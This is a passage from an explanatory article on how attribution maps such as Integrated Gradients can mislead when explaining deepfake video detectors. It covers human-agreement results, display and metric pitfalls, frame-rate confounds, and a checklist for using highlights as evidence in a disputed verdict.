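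Researchers applied the method to a detector that examines single frames and to one that examines optical flow. Eight annotators marked the most suspicious parts of the face in 27 deepfake videos. The method's maps agreed moderately with the annotators' choices, with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 45% and 53%. The part the annotators chose most often appeared in the map for 63% of the videos with the frame-based detector and 41% with the flow-based one.

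These results concern plausibility. Agreement with people may not show whether the detectors used real or accidental cues, as Solopova and colleagues hoped it would, because a detector can rely on compression around the mouth while people notice the mouth's shape. The team also chose which inner layer to use partly by how clear its maps looked, and included neither IG nor a control map.

Their measures of steadiness have a similar weakness, because a fixed blob would overlap perfectly from frame to frame and never move. As its formula is written, their temporal consistency score is the average share of the picture that the highlight covers. The score was 0.86 for deepfakes with the flow-based detector, so the highlights covered 86% of the picture on average.

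### Evidence that has no location

A distorted hand is easy to highlight, but a generator may also leave a faint statistical pattern across the entire frame. Even if an attribution map gives every region its correct share of that evidence, the resulting highlight can be misleading.

Rescaling a map for display so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1 can exaggerate small differences between regions. If four regions contribute 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 to a detector's score, one appears at full strength and another disappears, although they differ by only 2%. When the evidence is spread this evenly, a perfect map can also fail to beat a random one in a deletion test. Removing the regions in the map's order gives an average remaining score of 1.49, and removing them in reverse order gives 1.51.

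In tests by Kuturin and colleagues, IG's advantage was smaller on fully generated images than on edited ones, and the same was true of occlusion and SmoothGrad. More spread-out evidence in the generated images could explain this, but the two sets contained different images and the generated set had only 60.

Fine patterns cause another problem. Suppose a detector looks for a faint checkerboard by adding the brightness of every other pixel and subtracting that of the rest. The table shows two neighbouring pixels from each of two regions, with a black baseline.

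| Region | Brightness | IG attributions | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, with the pattern | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.51, −0.49 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Bright, without the pattern | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, −0.90 | 0 | 1.80 |

The signed sums show that only the grey region contains evidence, but a display of absolute values would highlight the bright region almost twice as strongly as the grey one.

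Some evidence lies in the timing of the whole clip. The detector ReStraV measures how directly a clip's features move from one frame to the next. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that its score on one benchmark fell from 0.85 to 0.60 when they converted every clip to 8 frames per second. Before the conversion, ReStraV's sampling repeated frames only in the generated clips; afterward, both real and generated clips had repeats. A highlight on a person in those clips would mark pixels that affected the detector's output, but a viewer couldn't tell from it that the detector was responding to repeated frames. For evidence like this, reporting the measured quantity beside its usual range in real footage would be clearer.

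### What a contested verdict would need

A highlight could support a disputed verdict if the people relying on it could also show the following.

- The detector rarely flags genuine footage of the same kind. They should measure its error rate on real clips from the same platform, with similar compression and frame rate. Cakiroglu and colleagues brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% by choosing the threshold on real clips from the new source. This had a cost, since the classifier based on ReStraV then caught 22% of generated clips instead of 39%.
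- The verdict survives ordinary processing. They should save the clip in several formats, resize it and change its frame rate, then report every score. If the verdict changes, the highlight explains only one version of the file.
- Another person can reproduce the map. The record should include the exact file, the detector's version, the target score, the baseline, the number of steps, the completeness gap and the display settings.
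- The method can find known manipulations. It should locate generated regions in hybrid videos better than a central blob does, and should stay weak on genuine regions pasted in the same way.
- The highlighted region matters in the disputed clip itself, because an average over other clips doesn't establish this. They could remove the region, then remove 99 randomly placed regions of the same size and shape. If the highlight were no better than a random placement, it would have only a 1% chance of causing the largest fall in the score. They should repeat the test with a different fill.
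- Genuine clips don't produce similar highlights. Solopova and colleagues found that their maps focused on similar parts of the face in real and fake videos, so a bright mark on a mouth may be normal for a detector.
- Someone can check the evidence without the detector. A highlight could direct an examiner to a hand that changes shape between frames, and the person who posted the clip could then dispute that observation or produce the original recording.
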